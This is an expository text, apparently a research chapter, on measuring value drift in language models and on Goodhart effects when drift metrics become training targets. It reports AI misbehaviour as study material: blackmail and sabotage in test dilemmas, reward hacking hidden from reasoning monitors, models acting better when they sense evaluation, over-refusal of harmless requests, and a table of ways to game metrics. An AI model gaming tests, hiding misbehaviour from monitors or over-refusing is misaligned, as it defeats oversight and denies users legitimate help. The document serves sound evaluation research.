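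## One index or a profile of dimensions

A *composite index* combines several drift metrics, or several dimensions of value, into one number, while a *value profile* reports the same measurements separately. An index can hide a large change in one dimension. A profile produces more false alarms, and the developer still has to decide from the separate results whether to release the updated model.

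### Scaling, weighting and adding

Economists have long ranked countries by composite indices of things like innovation, and OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains how to build one. The builder puts all the measurements on a common scale, gives each a weight, and combines them, usually by adding:

*I* = Σ *wⱼxⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is the scaled score on dimension *j*, and the weights *wⱼ* sum to 1. Each step involves assumptions, which updates A and B illustrate. On the two judge rubrics, A raised even-handedness by 0.8 points and lowered privacy protection by 0.6. B left even-handedness unchanged and lowered privacy protection by 1.2.

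*Min-max scaling* subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. Replies could score only 3 or 7 for even-handedness, a range of 4, but anything from 1 to 7 for privacy, a range of 6. On the raw scores, A's gain was only a third larger than its loss, but after scaling the changes are +0.20 and −0.10, so the gain is twice the loss. Scaling therefore acts as hidden weights. *Z-scores*, which divide by the standard deviation rather than the range, give extreme values more influence. With either method, the evaluator should keep the original scaling constants for later versions, or old scores will change whenever a new model is added.

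With equal weights, the index rises by 0.05 under A and falls by 0.10 under B. If even-handedness had a weight below one-third, the index would fall under A too. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. If three measures of tone and one of honesty each get a quarter of the weight, for example, tone counts three times as much as honesty. An index also counts one change twice if it includes two measures that nearly always move together. The judge's scores for self-interest and harmful requests moved together this way in Kaplan's comparisons, so an index containing both might mostly measure one general decline in alignment.

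Published indices for AI agents differ in their weights. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measures in four groups, with a weight of 0.30 on consistent responses and 0.25 on tool use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) puts a weight of 0.6 on the rate of broken rules and 0.4 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between an agent's recent and earlier actions. The divergence rises with any change, good or bad. If an agent's rate of broken rules fell by 10 percentage points and the divergence rose by 0.15, the index would stay the same even though the agent was breaking fewer rules.

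Adding scores also assumes that a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another, at a rate set by the weights. With equal weights, a 10-point drop in flattery offsets a 10-point rise in help with weapons, a trade few people would accept.

A *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes such trades harder. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. For this reason, *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) uses a geometric mean in its stability index for AI systems.

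When scores are high, as they usually are for released models, the geometric mean reveals a drop in one dimension little better than the ordinary average does. Suppose a model scores 90 on each of seven dimensions, and then one score falls to 76. The ordinary average drops to 88.0 and the geometric mean to 87.9. The gap becomes large only if a score collapses. If that score fell to 10 instead, the ordinary average would be 78.6 and the geometric mean 65.8.

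### A large fall in one dimension

In that example, one of seven equally weighted dimensions fell by 14 points, so the ordinary average fell by 2. If the other six had each risen by about 2.3 points, the average would not have moved.

Something similar happened in a preliminary run by Kaplan. It tested Qwen on 47 questions, each in six wordings, covering seven dimensions that included honesty and resistance to pushback. After Qwen was fine-tuned on entirely harmful medical advice, its overall share of aligned replies fell by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score on acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. If all seven dimensions counted equally, those two falls alone would have lowered the overall score by almost 5 points, so the other five scores must have risen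 slightly on average, perhaps by chance.

The interval is consistent with a real overall fall of up to 8 points, so a larger battery might have detected one. Even then, the overall score would have looked like a mild, general decline instead of a sharp change in how the model treats its own power.

### Signed and absolute averages

Using the absolute size of each change keeps rises and falls from canceling out. Fan and colleagues audited four open model lines on five benchmarks, covering 40 changes between neighboring generations. The average absolute change was 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 expected from noise alone. The average signed change, calculated from their published scores, was only +2.3 because 19 of the 40 changes were declines.

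The step from the first to the second Gemma is a good example.

| Benchmark | First Gemma | Second Gemma | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.8 | 35.2 | −9.6 |
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 31.7 | 30.3 | −1.4 |
| ToxiGen (recognizing toxic text) | 62.7 | 68.3 | +5.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 55.5 | 51.2 | −4.3 |
| XSTest (refusing the right requests) | 64.2 | 77.8 | +13.6 |
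| Signed average | | | +0.8 |
| Absolute average | | | 6.9 |

With 200 items per benchmark, the smaller changes could be chance, but the two largest probably aren't. A reader who saw only the signed average would think almost nothing had changed. The absolute average shows that scores did change, but it would be the same if every change had gone in the opposite direction. Across all four lines, truthfulness fell by 3.1 points per generation while the overall score rose, and the signed average doesn't show that decline either.

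An absolute average, like a divergence, is above zero even without drift, so a reading of 2 points in this audit would not be evidence of drift. The audit used small models and nonstandard versions of four of the five benchmarks, so its scores shouldn't be compared with published ones.

### SAHOO's drift index

SAHOO, the composite index mentioned earlier, monitors a model that repeatedly revises its own work. The index compares the model's current reply with its first one in four ways.

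| Component | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Half the cosine distance between the two replies' embeddings | 0.38 |
| Distributional | Wasserstein distance between sets of embeddings | 0.29 |
| Structural | Changes in length, line count, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies | 0.12 |

The weights were chosen to match people's labels of drift on a small set of trial tasks. The system raises an alarm and stops the revisions when the weighted sum exceeds 0.44. The semantic, structural and lexical components can't exceed 1, and their weights are small enough that none of them can trigger the alarm alone.

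The index is also far more sensitive to format than to stance. In the earlier example, changing "legal" to "illegal" reversed the statement's opinion but left an embedding similarity of 0.87. That reversal would give a semantic component of 0.065 and add 0.025 to the index. A reply that kept its opinion but doubled every structural feature would add 0.21, more than eight times as much. The distributional component also uses embeddings, so it probably wouldn't make up the difference.

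Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on 189 programming, math and truthfulness tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its answers up to 20 times, following feedback in its prompts. The test apparently didn't involve fine-tuning or replacing the model. Only the truthfulness tasks had much to do with values. On those tasks, a separate rule check found that the model broke explicit rules 170 times, most often by making up facts, while the average index was 0.35, below the alarm level.

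The paper reports two different figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the revisions settled down, so its numbers may be unreliable. But the limits of the index follow from its formula and don't depend on those numbers.

### An entropy measure that ignores direction

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) also reduces a model's behavior to one number. A classifier sorts replies into five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and irrelevant. Fadli then calculates "ethical entropy" by applying the entropy formula from Graham and colleagues' incoherence score to the share of replies in each class.

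The formula uses the shares but not what the classes mean, so it can't distinguish reliably good behavior from reliably bad behavior.

| Replies to a prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All helpful and aligned | 0 |
| All helpful but misaligned | 0 |
| 90% aligned, 10% misaligned | 0.33 nats |
| 10% aligned, 90% misaligned | 0.33 nats |

Fadli suggests that regulators could cap entropy at 0.2 nats. A model that always gave misaligned help would meet that limit, but one that gave aligned help 90% of the time would exceed it.

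The proposed alarm would also go off constantly. It samples 50 replies to each new prompt and goes off if the entropy rises or falls by more than 0.001 nats from the previous prompt's. If all 50 replies to one prompt are aligned and 49 of 50 are aligned on the next, the entropy rises by 0.098 nats, almost 100 times the threshold. An improvement would trigger retraining just as a decline would.

In Fadli's experiments, well-aligned models had an average entropy of 0.12 nats and less aligned ones 0.70. The lower figure may reflect better behavior, but training also tends to make models more consistent, which lowers entropy by itself. Fadli also reports that entropy in the less aligned models grew by about 0.013 nats per step over 1,000 simulated steps. That would add up to about 13 nats, but the entropy of five classes can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

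The classifier is more useful than the index built on it. It reached 94% accuracy on labeled replies, and publishing the five shares would show whether misaligned answers had replaced aligned ones.

### False alarms in a profile

A profile can produce more false alarms than a single index. If an evaluator tests each of seven independent dimensions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm for a model whose values haven't changed is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. A company that updates such a model every month would get false alarms on three or four updates a year.

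The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each dimension's p-value has to fall below about 0.7%. Detecting a given change in one dimension then takes about 60% more data.

Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which tests the correction for multiple comparisons covers. Facchini found that Google's newer model favored founders from prestigious universities by €11,090 less than its predecessor did. The p-value was 0.040 when corrected for only the nine tests on that pair of models, but 0.160 when corrected for all 36 tests in the comparison of old and new models. Either choice is defensible, so an evaluator should choose before seeing the results.

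Picking out the dimension that changed most also exaggerates the change. When Kaplan wrote new questions about self-interest, the measured fall shrank from 18 points to 12. The drift was real, but self-interest had stood out partly by chance.

An index avoids most of this because it needs only one test. It is also more precise when many dimensions move together. Suppose the change in each of seven dimensions has a standard error of 4 points, with independent errors. The table shows how often three methods would raise an alarm, each with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The last method divides each change by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up.

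| Method | One falls 14 points | One falls 14, six rise 2.3 | All seven fall 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven | 26% | 5% | 75% |
| Seven corrected tests | 80% | 81% | 28% |
| Sum of squared changes | 72% | 80% | 44% |

Of the three, the average is the best at detecting a small decline across all dimensions and the worst at detecting a large fall in one. Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling out and works reasonably well in both cases, but like an average of absolute changes, it doesn't show direction. The separate tests are better for an evaluator who expects changes to be concentrated in a few dimensions, as they were in Kaplan's preliminary run.

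If honesty improves after an update but acceptance of oversight declines, someone has to decide whether the update is acceptable, because no method of testing can settle that. People who read a profile and decide case by case are also weighting the dimensions, but they don't write the weights down, and they can change them to favor an update they already want to release.

### Designs in between

One compromise is to report only the dimension that declined most, so that improvements elsewhere can't hide the decline. But the lowest of several noisy readings is biased downward. With seven dimensions and a standard error of 4 points, the worst one would appear to fall by 5.4 points on average even if nothing had changed. Keeping false alarms at 5% would require an alarm threshold of about 10 points. This metric also gives the same reading whether one dimension fell by 12 points or all seven did.

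Alternatively, a developer can set limits on a few dimensions and report the rest without limits. For example, one limit might block any update that raises harmful compliance by more than 2 points, regardless of other gains. SAHOO's separate rule checks work similarly. Choosing the dimensions and limits is still a value judgment, but outsiders can read it and object to it.

As with rare failures, the rule should require evidence that the limit holds, which here means a confidence interval that excludes any decline larger than the limit. But limits on many dimensions would block too many good updates. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent limits, it has a 48% chance of passing them all. Limits work best on the few dimensions where a decline would be unacceptable, with enough questions to measure each one precisely.

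A developer can also publish an index together with its profile. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, did this when they studied how the choice of training examples affects a model's behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a large pool of examples, chosen at random or by different rules. They measured eight dimensions, including refusals, sycophancy and length, and computed a drift size relative to random selection:

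*D* = √(Σ (Δ*ⱼ* / σ*ⱼ*)²)

Here Δ*ⱼ* is the change in dimension *j*, and σ*ⱼ* is how much that dimension varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The table shows part of the profile for two of the rules, one for choosing examples that the model predicted poorly and one for choosing examples with high quality ratings.

| Examples chosen | Drift size | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy errors |
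|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Poorly predicted | 0.42 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| High quality | 0.36 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |

The two drift sizes are similar, but one rule made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and the other made it refuse more. Zeng and colleagues therefore always report the signed changes next to the drift size. They flag dimensions using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among those flagged. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and suits a profile meant to show where to look more closely.

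The published drift sizes don't seem to match the formula. Unless the weights were small, a total of 0.42 would mean that no dimension moved by even half of its normal variation between runs, yet the paper describes the drift as large and reproducible. Readers can still interpret the profile without the index because its percentages have a plain meaning. An evaluator could use a correctly scaled drift size to decide which updates to examine first, but would still need limits on particular dimensions to decide which updates to release.

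## When a metric becomes a training target

A developer who uses a drift metric to decide which update to release is selecting for models that do well on that metric. *Goodhart's law* is that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it for once they make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, though *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. A drift metric used as a target could improve while the model's values stay the same or get worse.

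### How a metric becomes a target

A metric most directly becomes a training target when it is part of the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scores come from the same judge and rubric that the evaluator uses to track drift, the model learns to score well with that judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model would try to raise a drift metric in its reward just as it would any other score.

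A metric can also guide the choice of training data. A developer might fine-tune a model on ten datasets, score each resulting model on the metric, and keep the dataset that produced the best score. The metric then affects what the model learns, even though it isn't used to score replies during training.

Sometimes a battery becomes training material by accident, when people publish its questions and later models train on web text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using models initially trained before Anthropic published the test scenarios.

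A developer can use a metric to choose which *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) to release. This selection is enough to distort the metric, even if the metric has no effect on training.

### Picking the best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints and measures the share of aligned replies from each, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The checkpoint with the highest score will therefore appear, on average, 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points better than the average checkpoint, purely because of measurement error.

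| Checkpoints compared | Average apparent gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

Selecting the checkpoint with the best reading can also hide real drift. If the update had lowered the true share of aligned replies by 5 points in all 20 checkpoints, the best reading would still average 0.6 points above the old version's true score.

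Usually some checkpoints really are better than others, and selection then brings a real gain as well as an apparent one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true quality and measurement error are independent and both follow normal distributions:

expected real gain = apparent gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

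If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error still has a standard deviation of 3, the best of 20 checkpoints appears to be 6.7 points above average. Its expected real gain is 6.7 × 4/13, or 2.1 points, so choosing it is worthwhile, but on average more than two-thirds of the apparent improvement is luck.

When a checkpoint is chosen for having the best score, luck may have improved that score. The remedy is to measure the checkpoint again and report only the new result. New questions are better than new replies to the old ones, since the old questions may have happened to favor that checkpoint.

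### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a target can go wrong, including selecting on noise. Drift metrics are vulnerable to all four.

The checkpoint example shows *regressional* Goodhart. The metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so anyone who selects on the metric partly selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind to beat, because a developer who knows the size of the errors can correct for them. But the correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores at the top of the range go with worse results.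 A judge that is usually accurate but occasionally gives full marks to a terrible reply is closer to the second case, although errors on a 7-point scale are bounded.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a model that refuses somewhat more harmful requests may have better judgment, but training that pushes its refusal rate toward 100% could produce a model like Kimi K2.6, which refused over 90% of prompts about harmless human proteins. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the relationship between metric and goal can change sharply outside the measured range.

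*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. In the LitmusValues experiment, models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer on HarmBench. Perhaps careful safety training produces both. If so, a developer who trained a model to choose privacy in dilemmas would raise its privacy ranking without making it less likely to help with cybercrime.

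In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with a different goal games the metric. A company could choose a set of tests that it knows its next model will pass. The model could also be the adversary, if it recognizes tests and behaves better during them. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavior-based alignment tests. Even if a model has no plan to deceive anyone, this awareness makes the results just as unrepresentative.

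### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a target stops being useful. They worked with *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used the gold model's judgments on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and check smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the replies.

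The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, in nats. The gain in gold score from reinforcement learning was close to

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

They also tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. There the gain followed

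*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

In both formulas, α describes how much early optimization helps, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The researchers worked out the best-of-*n* formula from results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*. If α = 1 and β = 0.5 (invented values), the peak is at *d* = 2.72, a divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls to 0.98 by *d* = 5 and to zero by *d* = 7.4. With further training, the model becomes worse than it was at the start. A developer who saw only the proxy score would see improvement throughout.

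Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. Penalizing divergence from the original model did not improve the best result at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early. A developer also cannot use divergence as a universal safety limit, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar gain, and a small, well-targeted change to a model can alter its behavior a great deal with little divergence.

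These experiments used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the curve might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, which learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these results, with GPT-4's comparisons used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The problem therefore remains without an explicit score, because preference pairs are still an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. A developer would need such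 a law to decide how many human judgments to collect.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about a measure of values. Their test makes Claude an agent in invented dilemmas where it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, and later on conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

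| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good on the test. But the researchers ran a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior, and the model trained on advice did best on it. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits.

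Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who sees a rate of 22% knows that something is wrong, but one who sees 1% may stop looking, although the wider problem remains. Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

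The advice probably carried over because it taught reasons as well as actions. In one step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. This is another reason not to infer a model's values from its good behavior in training.

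A similar gap can appear between chat and agent tasks. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough when people mainly used models to chat, but not once models began to act as agents. In the cheating experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Kaplan cites, safety training fixed a model's chat answers but not its behavior in agent tasks. But the gap isn't inevitable, since training on the advice data, which was also only chat, improved behavior in the agent dilemmas.

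However, the researchers tried many datasets and compared them on the same dilemmas, so the metric guided their choice of data. This selection may have made the best results look slightly better than they were, but it can't explain a drop from 22% to 1%. It also makes the audit important as a separate check.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also spoil a metric that a developer wanted to keep for monitoring. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

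Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model's reasoning mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have recorded an improvement, even though examining the solutions would have shown that the model was cheating more.

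In a comparable run whose scoring did not include the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop writing about hacking in the penalized run. It may not have caused the rise in hacking, since models often learn shortcuts during reinforcement learning anyway. Although this was only one small run, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

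### A search for gaming that found none

Optimizing against a judge doesn't always produce noticeable gaming. Zhang and Yang had a model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds, following a judge's feedback each time. As a control, the model also revised 20 proposals without that feedback. When the judge scored the proposals again, they had improved by 0.30 standard deviations. These new scores were about the same as those from the revision rounds, so the gain was not just luck in scoring.

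Judges from another model family rated the proposals revised with feedback only 0.06 SD above the controls, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.30. Zhang and Yang conclude that they can rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 SD or more. This conclusion seems too strong, because a trick that worked only on the original judge would not raise other judges' scores. A second result supports them somewhat. If the revisions had exploited the original judge's quirks, the gains should have carried over least to other judges on the proposals it scored most idiosyncratically, but the correlation was weak (0.16) and could easily be due to chance.

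The experiment also put little pressure on the judge, because the judge kept no memory between rounds, the revisions were mild, and no model was trained. Zhang and Yang acknowledge that an effect of 0.10 to 0.25 SD is still possible. On the privacy rubric, 0.25 SD would be about 0.5 points, nearly enough to hide the drop of 0.6 under update A. Rosu and Wang's auditor, which trained on its score, faced much more pressure and did learn to game the score. Both results are compatible with the overoptimization curve, on which early gains are mostly real.

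### Metrics that are easy to satisfy

When nobody trains on a metric, its blind spot matters only if the model's values happen to drift into it. Training on the metric pushes the model toward the blind spot whenever that is easier than actually changing its values. The table lists the easiest way to satisfy each metric. These entries are inferred from the blind spots, not from an experiment comparing the metrics.

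| Metric | How to satisfy it without the intended values |
|---|---|
| Refusals counted by phrase | Say "sorry", then help anyway |
| Embedding distance | Keep the old wording and change the few words that carry the stance |
| Contradiction rate | Always answer "neither side" |
| Divergence on a fixed battery | Memorize the old version's answers |
| Value ranking or fitted utilities | Learn which option to pick in forced choices |
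| Judge's score | Write in the style the judge prefers |
| Rate of severe failures | Behave well only in tests, or hide the failures |

Phrase counts, embedding distances and contradiction rates are probably the easiest metrics to satisfy, because the model only has to change its wording or learn one habitual answer. To satisfy a fixed battery, it has to memorize a few hundred answers, which fine-tuning can easily achieve. How hard a judge score is to satisfy depends on the task and rubric. A model can satisfy a short rubric for single replies by changing its tone, but in a long agent task it has to act well over many steps.

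Failure rates are probably hardest to game when evaluators measure them on replayed conversations and check actual outcomes. A model can't memorize a million conversations, and it rarely recognizes replayed ones as tests. If an agent deletes another team's file, evaluators can see that the file is missing, whatever the agent says it did. But these measurements take too many resources for a developer to use them to compare every checkpoint.

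### Remedies and their costs

The most useful protection is a *held-out metric*, one that isn't used in the reward or to choose data or checkpoints. It should differ in kind from the metrics used for those purposes. If Kutasov and colleagues had only written new dilemmas of the same type, they would probably have found another rate near 1% and missed what the audit revealed.

A held-out metric becomes less reliable with repeated use once it can block a release. Suppose it catches a bad update 80% of the time. If the developer retrains after each failure and every new version is equally bad, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developer should record how many versions it tests and use new questions after a failure.

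Developers can also *rotate* metrics, replacing the questions or the judge before models adapt to them. Gao and colleagues estimate that if training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score would rise by an extra β*d* ln *k*. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the gain at *d* = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every new reward model works as well as the first. The formula can hold only up to some number of stages. Rotation doesn't reduce selection on noise or correct a bias that all the metrics share. Each change also interrupts the drift record until the evaluator has measured the old model version with the new metric.

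The strictest remedy is to measure a behavior and never train on the result, as Google does with written reasoning. This keeps the metric informative, but the developer gives up the most direct way to correct the problems it reveals. If an audit finds that a model blackmails people, the developer should correct the model, even if that makes the audit less informative.

Kutasov and colleagues used the dilemmas to detect a problem, looked for its cause, and wrote training data that addressed the cause without resembling the test. Then they checked the result with a separate audit. This approach takes longer than training on the failures, and the diagnosis may be wrong. They consider training on the failures sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, because the test then covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

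A metric should stay more meaningful the less a developer uses it to shape the model. Using a metric to choose one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information to the model. A reward that scores millions of replies can convey far more. A developer could therefore train on one broad measure, use a second to choose checkpoints, and keep a third, based on a different method, for the final release decision.

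Outside evaluators can also keep some of their questions secret. This prevents companies from training on those questions, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether they are any good. Publishing old questions as new ones replace them would let others examine the method, though only after the results had influenced decisions.
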